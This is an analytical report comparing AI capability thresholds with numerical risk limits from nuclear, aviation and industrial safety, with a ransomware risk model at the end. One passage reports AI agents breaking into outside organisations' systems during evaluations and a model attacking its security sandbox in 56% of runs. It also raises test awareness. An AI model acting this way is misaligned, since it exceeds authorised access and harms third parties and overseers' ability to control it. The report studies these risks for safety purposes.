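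Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. A model that does badly on a biology benchmark probably adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out much of the work of developing a weapon. They did not find strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but still considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified because the tests could not rule out the possibility.

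A rule that applies whenever a company can't rule out a danger depends on the company's tests as well as on the model. Once every new model passes a test for a dangerous capability, the company loses one way of showing that a model is safe, even if the danger hasn't changed. The rule also stops distinguishing a model slightly over the threshold from one far beyond it.

### The novice laboratory trial

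A month after Anthropic's decision, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues began testing whether models of that period helped novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the companies' safety filters. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, their tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

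The main question was whether people would complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

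The models were less useful than their benchmark scores suggested. They often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Some participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse.

However, the trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. So few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on biological refusal tests, also points out this weakness. In the earlier example of deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit, a model without safeguards was allowed to raise attackers' chances by at most 1.5-fold. The trial's interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so even the largest trial of its kind could not show whether the models exceeded that limit.

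It is also unclear how the results would carry over to a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. But they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study the tasks between sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer models and tools may help more.

The trial suggests that Claude Opus 4 gave novices modest practical help, so Anthropic's safeguards may have been unnecessary. But the company could not have known this in May 2025, because Hong and colleagues published their results nine months later. Newer models, including GPT-5, came out before the trial ended. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had also predicted a much larger effect, with 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group completing the core tasks.

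Tests without laboratory work can give a different impression. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Gupta and colleagues asked novices to write attack plans, which specialists scored without knowing who had used a model. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A company that based its threshold on the quality of the instructions could therefore have raised an alarm about all four kinds of weapon, while one that relied on measured uplift would have raised an alarm only about radiological weapons.

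### Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI has also taken precautions before it was certain that a model had reached a threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the High capability threshold in biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

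On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and by 1 September it had concluded that the model was. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for attacking known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In further tests led by experts, Astra developed working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

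This evidence is much more direct than the evidence about Claude Opus 4. In a cyber test, a model can attack the same software that criminals do, and the attack either works or fails. No company can responsibly ask a novice to build a biological weapon, so biological tests have to use harmless substitutes. Capability thresholds are therefore easier to apply in cybersecurity than in biology, where a company may still be unsure about one model's abilities when it releases the next.

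### What capability tests leave out

Even a conclusive capability test measures only part of the risk. For example, it doesn't measure a model's propensities. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, and Anthropic's models also entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Neither developer had intended this. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a model can cause harm before release, when the safeguards on public products may not be in use. OpenAI believes that those safeguards would have prevented it. OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical, the level at which its framework requires safeguards throughout development. The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the break-in doesn't prove that the Critical level is in the wrong place.

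OpenAI then designed a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates as High, tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards. Astra, which is more capable, never did. Ranking the two models by capability would therefore have put them in the wrong order for this kind of danger. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. A later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, so good behaviour in one version is weak evidence that the next will behave well.

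OpenAI's framework partly covers propensity. It lists a model's tendency to undermine safeguards as a subject for research, and requires the company to account for any such tendency in its safeguards. But this requirement applies only to models that have already reached High or Critical in another field.

The risk also depends on who has access to the model. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The model is still Critical, but far fewer people can use those features in an attack. Releasing a model's weights raises the risk, since anyone can then try to remove its safeguards. OpenAI partly accounts for this by requiring a new assessment when a change, such as releasing the weights, makes an earlier one outdated.

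Capability tests also leave out the scale of misuse, as the electricity example showed. OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity partly accounts for scale by including automation, which lets attackers do more, but the wording of its High level in biology does not.

Finally, the risk depends on society's defences. OpenAI said it was reporting the two flaws that Astra had found to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers repair the flaws, Astra will be just as skilled but will have fewer ways to do harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) points out that information may not be enough for an attacker who lacks a laboratory or dangerous materials. The Forum recommends considering protections along the whole supply chain, many of which have nothing to do with AI. Anthropic's test of DNA design partly does this, because it includes screening that a real attacker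 might have to get past.

### The case for a cautious trigger

Defenders of capability thresholds accept that capability is an indirect measure of risk. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence and using the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further risk assessment or more safeguards. A threshold used this way can be useful even if it causes some false alarms.

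False alarms can be worth accepting when safeguards cost much less than the harm they might prevent. Suppose that safeguards cost $100 million a year and would prevent $2 billion of expected harm a year if a model were dangerous. They would be worth having if the chance that the model was dangerous was more than 5%, and a company that couldn't rule out the danger might reasonably think the chance was at least that high. Anthropic's biological filters were a good candidate for this kind of precaution because the company expected them to add only moderate computing costs and affect a narrow range of conversations, and it could turn them off if it later found them unnecessary.

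The argument becomes weaker as the response becomes more expensive. Halting development to prevent the same harm, at a cost to the company of $1 billion a year, would be justified only if the chance that the model was dangerous were above 50%. Evidence that justifies a filter may therefore be too weak to justify a halt.

Setting a threshold lower also doesn't help with dangers that the test doesn't measure. OpenAI could have set its cyber thresholds much lower and still not learned from them that its agents might attack systems outside their assigned task. To find that out, a developer has to test and monitor how its models behave, including models below every capability threshold.

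## Numerical risk limits in other industries and whether they carry over to AI

People who want AI developers to limit risk directly often cite nuclear power and aviation. Regulators in both industries use numerical limits, some as strict as one failure in a billion hours. But these limits have a smaller role than the comparison suggests, and regulators combine them with engineering rules that apply whatever the estimated probability of failure.

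### The American nuclear goals

For about two decades, the United States regulated nuclear reactors without using probabilities. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define it. Regulators chose certain severe accidents and checked that a plant could withstand them under pessimistic assumptions. They also required defence in depth, meaning several barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public, so that one failure couldn't cause a disaster. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nobody had a method for quantifying the risk of the most common type of American reactor until 1975.

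In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed limiting the frequency of reactor accidents according to how much radioactive iodine they would release. In 1973 American regulatory staff suggested that a reactor should have a serious accident less than once in a million years of operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up the idea after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Its expert advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980, and after workshops and public comment the Commission tested a version for two years. It adopted the final policy in 1986.

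Under the policy's two general goals, nuclear plants should not add significantly to anyone's risk of death and should pose no greater risk to society than competing ways to generate electricity. Two health objectives make these goals measurable. For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

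The Commission thought 0.1% was low enough that people living nearby "would have no special concern", but added that a higher figure wouldn't necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters preferred 1%. The Commission could choose between these figures without knowing how risky any reactor was.

Checking a plant against the health objectives is hard because the result depends on the weather, the local population and how quickly people can evacuate. Regulators therefore use two limits that depend more directly on the plant itself.

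| What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| A large release of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Prompt death of an average person within a mile | About 1 in 2 million per year |
| Fatal cancer in an average person within ten miles | About 1 in 500,000 per year |

The first three limits are consistent with each other under simple assumptions. If the containment building fails in at most one tenth of core-damage accidents, a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years leads to a large early release at most once in 100,000 reactor-years. If such a release gives the average person within a mile a 5% chance of dying, that person's yearly risk of death from such a release is at most 1 in 2 million.

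Koessler and colleagues recommend this method for AI, with a dangerous capability in place of core damage. The nuclear history also shows how the method can go wrong. The 1986 policy suggested a further guideline, under which a plant would have a "large release" less than once in a million reactor-years. The Commission's staff spent years trying to define a large release, but found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. In 1993 the Commission let them stop. An AI company that derived a capability threshold from a risk limit could similarly end up with a much stricter or looser policy than it intended.

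### Numbers that inform decisions

In nuclear regulation, an approach is *risk-based* if a limit on risk determines the decision and *risk-informed* if the limit is one consideration among several. The American approach is risk-informed, so officials also consider other evidence, such as the number of barriers and the size of the safety margins. Under the 1986 policy, the goals cannot replace ordinary regulations or be the only basis for a licensing decision. Another NRC document calls the policy "not a regulation", although the policy influenced later rules.

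In 1990 the Commission looked at risk assessments for a sample of plants and found that the estimated risks were below the limits set by the health objectives. But it decided that the estimates were too uncertain to make those limits licensing requirements. It presumes that a plant gives adequate protection if it complies with the regulations, but can demand more if it learns of a new danger.

Regulators still use the numbers to judge whether the regulations are strict enough for plants in general and whether existing plants need improvements. For example, a change that lowers the yearly chance of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 clearly counts as substantial, and staff then consider whether it is worth the cost. If a plant's estimated core-damage rate is above 1 in 10,000 a year, the agency expects any risk-informed change to the plant's licence to reduce that rate or leave it unchanged,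 but the plant doesn't automatically have to close. SaferAI's scheme would be stricter, because a developer whose safeguards fell below the required level would have to pause.

The goals also leave out some important harms. In 1983 the Commission excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. It has never set a goal for land contamination. Its staff raised the issue in 2000 but advised against a numerical goal, partly because the available tools could not predict such damage well. They raised it again after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

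### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known limit is that each failure in an aircraft's systems that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and derived the lower limit for each failure from that rate.

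| Step | Rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 1 in 1 million |
| The roughly 10% that come from the design of aircraft systems | 1 in 10 million |
| Each of 100 possible catastrophic failures | 1 in 1 billion |

The regulators assumed that an aircraft would have no more than a hundred possible failures because adding up the probabilities of every failure was impractical. If an aircraft had 1,000 of them, each exactly at the limit, the total would be ten times the rate the regulators wanted. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it set a separate limit for each way a model could cause a catastrophe, since nobody knows how many such ways there are.

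The limits are looser for failures with less serious consequences. A failure that could kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers is allowed about once in 10 million flight hours, and one that could cause minor injuries is allowed about once in 100,000.

The FAA also applies rules that don't depend on these figures. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems. An applicant also can't rely on a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency describes its figures as a supplement to engineering judgment, not as goals for the overall accident rate. It has kept them since the Concorde programme because aircraft designed under the whole system have had an acceptable safety record. That record supports using the numbers and engineering rules together, but it doesn't show how safe aircraft would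 be with the numbers alone.

The agency uses other methods where it can't estimate a probability. Too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate how likely each scenario is, so the agency requires certain design features or reliability tests for escape equipment. It also considers it infeasible to quantify errors by pilots or maintenance workers. Its definition of the outside events that designers must consider excludes sabotage.

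A limit also gives little protection if engineers misjudge how serious a failure is. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had not classified unwanted activation of a new flight-control function as catastrophic. The function relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in 2020, and the Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how long pilots will take to react.

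### Safety integrity levels and the British limits

Chemical plants and refineries have automatic systems that shut down equipment when something goes wrong. Engineers use a *safety integrity level* (SIL), defined in the international standard IEC 61508, to specify how reliable such a system must be. For systems that rarely have to act, the levels are as follows.

| Level | Chance that the system fails when needed |
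|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

A company can work out the safety integrity level (SIL) it needs from a limit on risk. Suppose a fuel tank's ordinary controls would let it overflow once in 50 years, and every overflow would cause a fatal explosion. If the company accepts a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of such an explosion, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to act, which requires SIL 3.

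This resembles setting a target for an AI developer's safeguards, the *s* in the formula for added risk. Engineers can test a shutdown valve repeatedly and expect similar valves to fail at a similar rate. But AI safeguards, unlike valves, face people trying to defeat them. Once someone publishes a way round a model's refusals, many people can use it, so the failure rate measured before release may no longer apply.

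Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates most other British workplaces, uses the same two figures for the public and a looser upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers.

Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a safety valve would prevent 0.3 deaths on average over the life of a plant, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is then £600,000. A £1 million valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to install it. A £20 million valve would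 cost more than 30 times the benefit, so the operator could probably refuse.

ALARP gives operators a reason to keep reducing risk even when it is well below the upper limit. Koessler and colleagues note that critics consider ALARP vague and think it can cause excessive caution and discourage innovation. British inspectors often begin by asking whether the operator follows recognised good practice, which doesn't require an estimate of the total risk. An AI regulator could do the same by asking why one developer lacks a safeguard that its competitors use. This would not work well for new dangers, because no developer would yet know what good practice was.

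### Limits for large accidents

A limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people one accident could kill. The 1986 nuclear objectives have this weakness because they limit the risk to an average person near the plant, and that limit is the same whether a thousand people live there or a million.

A *frequency-fatality curve*, or F–N curve, shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the frequency, F. A regulator draws a limit line across the graph, and the estimated curve for a plant should stay below it.

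The slope of the line reflects how much worse the regulator considers large accidents. Britain and Hong Kong require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be ten times as rare, while the Netherlands uses a steeper slope that requires it to be a hundred times as rare. The table gives the values for hazardous industrial sites. The British figures come from extending a line through the Health and Safety Executive's reference point of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year.

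| | At least 10 deaths | At least 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Hong Kong | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Netherlands | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

For accidents that kill at least 100 people, the British figure is a thousand times the Dutch one. Risk above the British line is intolerable, and below it the operator must still apply ALARP. The Dutch line is a guide value that local authorities can exceed if they explain why, so actual practice may differ less than the figures in the table.

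American experts disagreed just as much when they were developing the nuclear goals. Researchers at General Atomics, a reactor company, proposed two possible limits on deaths from radiation-induced cancer. For an accident expected once in 10,000 reactor-years, one limit was 100 deaths and the other was 0.1. According to the NRC history, the advisory committee wanted to give early deaths in large accidents slightly more weight. Under its formula, one accident that killed 100 people would count as much as about 250 separate deaths.

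An AI regulator couldn't simply copy another industry's accepted figure, because regulators have accepted very different figures. It could still borrow the F–N curve, which plots how often accidents are expected to kill at least a given number of people. The disasters that most concern AI developers could kill thousands of people who live nowhere near the company, and a limit on the risk to the average neighbour wouldn't cover those deaths.

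### Predictions and actual reactor accidents

The *Reactor Safety Study*, which American regulators published in 1975, was the first full estimate of the risk from commercial reactors. It combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts using event trees and fault trees, and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its summary made the danger from nuclear power look very small compared with more familiar risks.

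In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the study's methods but criticised its results. They could not say whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it greatly understated the uncertainty in them. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

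The accident did not prove the estimate wrong, since a rare event can happen early. It also supported part of the study's analysis, which had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of danger while regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The method was therefore useful for finding weaknesses, even though its overall probability estimate was unreliable.

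The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have melted a large part of at least one core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The table shows how surprising this record would be at different accident rates, assuming accidents are independent.

| Rate of core-melt accidents per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
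|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000, the 1975 estimate | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is consistent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 and gives some reason to doubt the 1975 estimate. It is hard to reconcile with an average rate of 1 in 100,000, a target the nuclear industry has adopted for new designs. But the record combines very different reactors. The Chernobyl design was never used commercially in the United States, and new plants may be safer than the average. Even without Chernobyl, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would give only about a 2% chance of two or more accidents.

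The count also depends on whether it covers accidents or reactors. Cores melted in three reactors at Fukushima, so counting reactors raises the total from three to five. The Fukushima reactors failed together because one tsunami knocked out most of the site's power supplies. An analyst who treated the reactors, or their backup systems, as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of all three failing.

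Estimates for individual plants can be unstable too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which have the same design and owner. Watts Bar initially appeared 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, but after recalculation it appeared only twice as likely. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in another type of reactor had been much less reliable in practice than estimated in the risk assessments. Because a critic chose these examples, they show how large such errors can be but not how often they happen.

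Even with half a century of operating data, analysts can only roughly check the nuclear industry's estimates of how often core damage occurs. They can't directly check whether plants meet the much lower limits on deaths. AI developers have less experience to draw on, so their estimates of rare disasters will probably remain uncertain for a long time.

### How much testing a limit would require

In 1993 two pairs of computer scientists, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in Britain and Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA, independently showed why the most critical software cannot be tested enough to confirm that it meets a strict limit.

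Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need enough failure-free hours that a program failing at that rate would have had only a 1% chance of lasting so long:

**e^(−λt) = 0.01, so t ≈ 4.6 ÷ λ**

For a limit of one failure per billion hours, the required testing time *t* is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 525 years. If the program failed once, the testers would need more time, and they might have to start again if the programmers changed the program.

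Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a program runs for a certain time without failing, an observer with almost no other information can be only about 50% confident that it will run for the same time again without failing. A year without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the program will run for the next ten years without one.

Running several versions of the program and comparing their answers doesn't solve the problem. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers often make similar mistakes, and Butler and Finelli showed that proving the failures independent would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

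Aviation therefore relies on the quality of the development process for its software. Engineers assess how serious a failure would be and work most rigorously on the most dangerous software. They have to link the code to written requirements, review it and test it thoroughly, with independent checks on the most important steps. The agency calls this *development assurance* and accepts it for complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively. Even then, engineers don't assign the software a probability of failure. The one-in-a-billion figure covers random equipment failures, not mistakes in the code.

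AI developers may not need such a strict limit, but they can still be unable to run enough tests to verify a looser one. To be 99% confident that a model fails in a particular way in fewer than one in a million conversations, a developer would need 4.6 million test conversations without a failure. This is possible if a computer can recognise the failures. But at that rate, a model used in a billion conversations a year could still fail 1,000 times a year. To show with the same confidence that it would fail less than once a year on average, the developer would need 4.6 billion test conversations without a failure.

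The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use. An attacker searches for the rare prompt that works, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations is a poor guide to whether a determined attacker will succeed. Aviation's solution cannot simply replace the missing tests, because it relies on engineers being able to trace the instructions in a flight computer to written requirements. An AI model acquires its behaviour through training, and researchers can explain only parts of it.

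### What carries over to AI

The most useful practice AI companies could adopt from these industries is deciding how much risk to accept before looking at a particular design. They could also set lower permitted probabilities for more severe harms, look for causes that would defeat several safeguards at once, and forbid any design in which one failure could cause a catastrophe. The ban on single failures is especially attractive because a company can apply it without knowing any probabilities. For example, it would rule out relying only on a model's refusals to prevent the development of biological weapons, because one successful method of bypassing them could lead to a catastrophe.

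The numbers are harder to transfer to AI, mainly because many of the disasters that AI companies worry about are attacks, while the American nuclear goals and the aviation limits both exclude sabotage. For attacks on nuclear plants, the regulator instead specifies what kind of attack a plant must be able to withstand, including the attackers' skills and equipment, and inspectors stage mock attacks to test the guards. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard similarly listed the types of thieves it had to stop. For attacks, then, nuclear practice gives more support to if-then rules based on ability than to a limit on probability.

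Numerical risk limits from other industries could be more useful for accidents caused by an AI system itself, such as an agent deleting a company's data by mistake. Companies could use counts of small accidents to estimate the rate of larger ones. These estimates would be less reliable if a model deliberately evaded its safeguards, because it would then behave more like an attacker than a faulty component.

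A second obstacle is that developers can't list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Aircraft manufacturers analyse a known set of functions within approved flying conditions. Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk management normally begins by defining a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse. An AI model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software that people combine with it, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A company could instead set limits for particular products, such as a customer service assistant with no internet access, but those limits would not cover the same model once customers connected it to other tools.

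AI models also change quickly. An aircraft type can fly for decades, which gives engineers time to learn from incidents and correct their estimates. When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, it assesses how the change affects the existing safety analysis. An AI company may replace a model within months, and the new one may have abilities the old one lacked. By the time researchers have measured how often a model fails, many of its users may have moved to the next one.

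The shortage of accident data makes it harder to choose a starting point for AI risk limits. The British regulators could begin with a rate of one severe accident per million flight hours, but AI has no comparable rate for catastrophes. There are records of cyberattacks, fraud and disease outbreaks, but few show whether AI made the harm more likely or worse.

Finally, the nuclear and aviation limits are enforceable because regulators can refuse permission. An American power company needs a licence to run a reactor, and a manufacturer needs a certificate before airlines can fly its new aircraft. The regulator can examine the company's calculations and reject its assumptions. No American or European agency licenses frontier AI models before release, so a developer that set its own limit would also judge whether its models met that limit. Legislators could remove this obstacle without waiting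 for better science, which most of the other obstacles require.

### The argument that nuclear regulators also started with poor data

Supporters of numerical limits can reply that nuclear regulators did not wait for reliable estimates either. When the advisory committee recommended goals in 1979, it admitted that risks were hard to quantify and that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision. It still expected numbers to provide "important yardsticks" for that judgment. In 1987 the committee acknowledged that nobody could calculate the risks precisely, but argued that regulators would make more consistent decisions with the goals than without them.

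The goals also came before most of the evidence needed to use them. In 1988 the Commission asked every licensed operator to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It did not require them to calculate probabilities, but by 1995 most operators had completed examinations that did so. Supporters of numerical limits could reasonably hope for something similar in AI. A published limit would give companies a reason to collect data on misuse, and researchers could use it to work out which estimates mattered most.

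This is a good argument for starting to use numerical limits, but not for letting them decide which models a company may release. In 1990, after 15 more years of research and with many reactors to study, the Commission still would not turn its numbers into licensing requirements. Nuclear regulators also started from a stronger position than AI developers. They had data on pumps and valves even when they had none on meltdowns, and detailed safety rules were already in place to protect the public if the estimates were wrong.

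AI companies have fewer established rules to rely on. If a company replaced its capability thresholds with a numerical limit, an optimistic estimate of risk could remove its main reason to hold a model back. A company that followed the nuclear example would keep its capability thresholds and use the limit to check whether they were strict enough, much as Koessler and colleagues propose.

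## How the probability of AI-caused harm is estimated

To check its capability thresholds against a risk limit, a company needs to estimate the risk. Too few harms from AI have been recorded to base an estimate on them, so researchers describe how a harm could happen, estimate each part of the description and combine the results. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that researchers have often built scenarios and put numbers on risk in separate projects. SaferAI has published a method that does both and has applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists SaferAI's work among the few publications that the field builds on.

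### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method as follows:

1. Choose a few scenarios that represent a wider area of risk.
2. Split each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
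5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a range for yearly harm.

For deliberate attacks, the quantities fit into one formula:

**yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success**

*N* in the earlier formula for added risk equals the number of attackers times the number of attempts each one makes. In this formula, AI can change all four quantities. The formula has no term for safeguards because the team assumes that attackers have full use of the model's abilities.

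The team chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, which gave 560 combinations in cybersecurity. They kept those that were realistic, had often happened before and seemed likely to become easier with AI. The nine they modelled range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of infrastructure. Choosing familiar attacks makes the estimates easier, but it could miss new kinds of attack that only AI makes possible. Murray and colleagues accept this because they are looking only about 12 months ahead.

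### A ransomware attack without AI

The most fully documented of the nine risk models is in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It concerns gangs of about ten people who rent ransomware from a larger criminal group and attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through an unrepaired software flaw, copy the company's files and encrypt the originals. Then they demand money to unlock the files and keep the copies private.

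To estimate the number of gangs, the team assumed there are 700 gangs and individuals who rent ransomware, and that about 200 of them are gangs of this size. It then assumed that 40% of these gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. This leaves about ten gangs.

The researchers chose an estimate of 200 attempted attacks per gang a year, after three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400. The lowest figure is based on how many attacks ten people could manage. They derived the other two from the number of successful attacks, assuming that about 10% of attempts succeed. They later calculated a success rate of 6.4%, which would raise these two figures to about 550 and 625.

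The success rate is based on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. The team left out three tactics that were optional or already covered by others, and assumed that scouting for targets and preparing tools always succeed. The gang must succeed at all nine remaining tactics.

| Step | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through a software flaw | 25% | 60% | 90% |
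| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather valuable files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the originals | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Each figure is the chance that the gang completes a step, given that it has completed the previous one, so the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the nine figures. Multiplying the most likely values gives 6.4%.

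Many of these figures are judgments, because criminals don't publish data on their failed attacks. For example, the researchers chose 50% for running malicious code after considering how many companies have detection software and whether a small company's staff would respond to its alerts in time. To test whether reviewers read such figures critically, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one expert could spot deliberately falsified figures.

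For the harm, the team assumed that 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000. The total, which the paper rounds to $0.8 million, completes the estimate:

**10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

Murray and colleagues check this against known ransom payments. In their scenario, each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year. They think roughly 3,000 people rent ransomware. If each earned about that much, ransoms would total around $600 million, not far from the $813 million recorded worldwide in 2024. But the result would be the same with one gang or forty, because the check uses only income per person. It also leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80% of the harm.

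### Linking benchmark scores to each step

The team used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five from each.

The researchers then asked experts to imagine that a certain task was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate how likely a gang with full access to that model would be to complete a given step. Experts answered this for five tasks of varying difficulty. An expert might say 62% for the easiest task and 80% for the hardest. Joining the five answers produces a curve, which anyone can use to estimate the probability for a new AI model from its score.

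Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario has ten quantities that AI might change, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

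For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists. Human experts and the simulated specialists both estimated the ransomware scenario, and their probabilities differed by no more than 6% on average. But the simulated specialists' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected AI to increase the total harm by much more, in some cases over ten times as much as the simulated specialists did.

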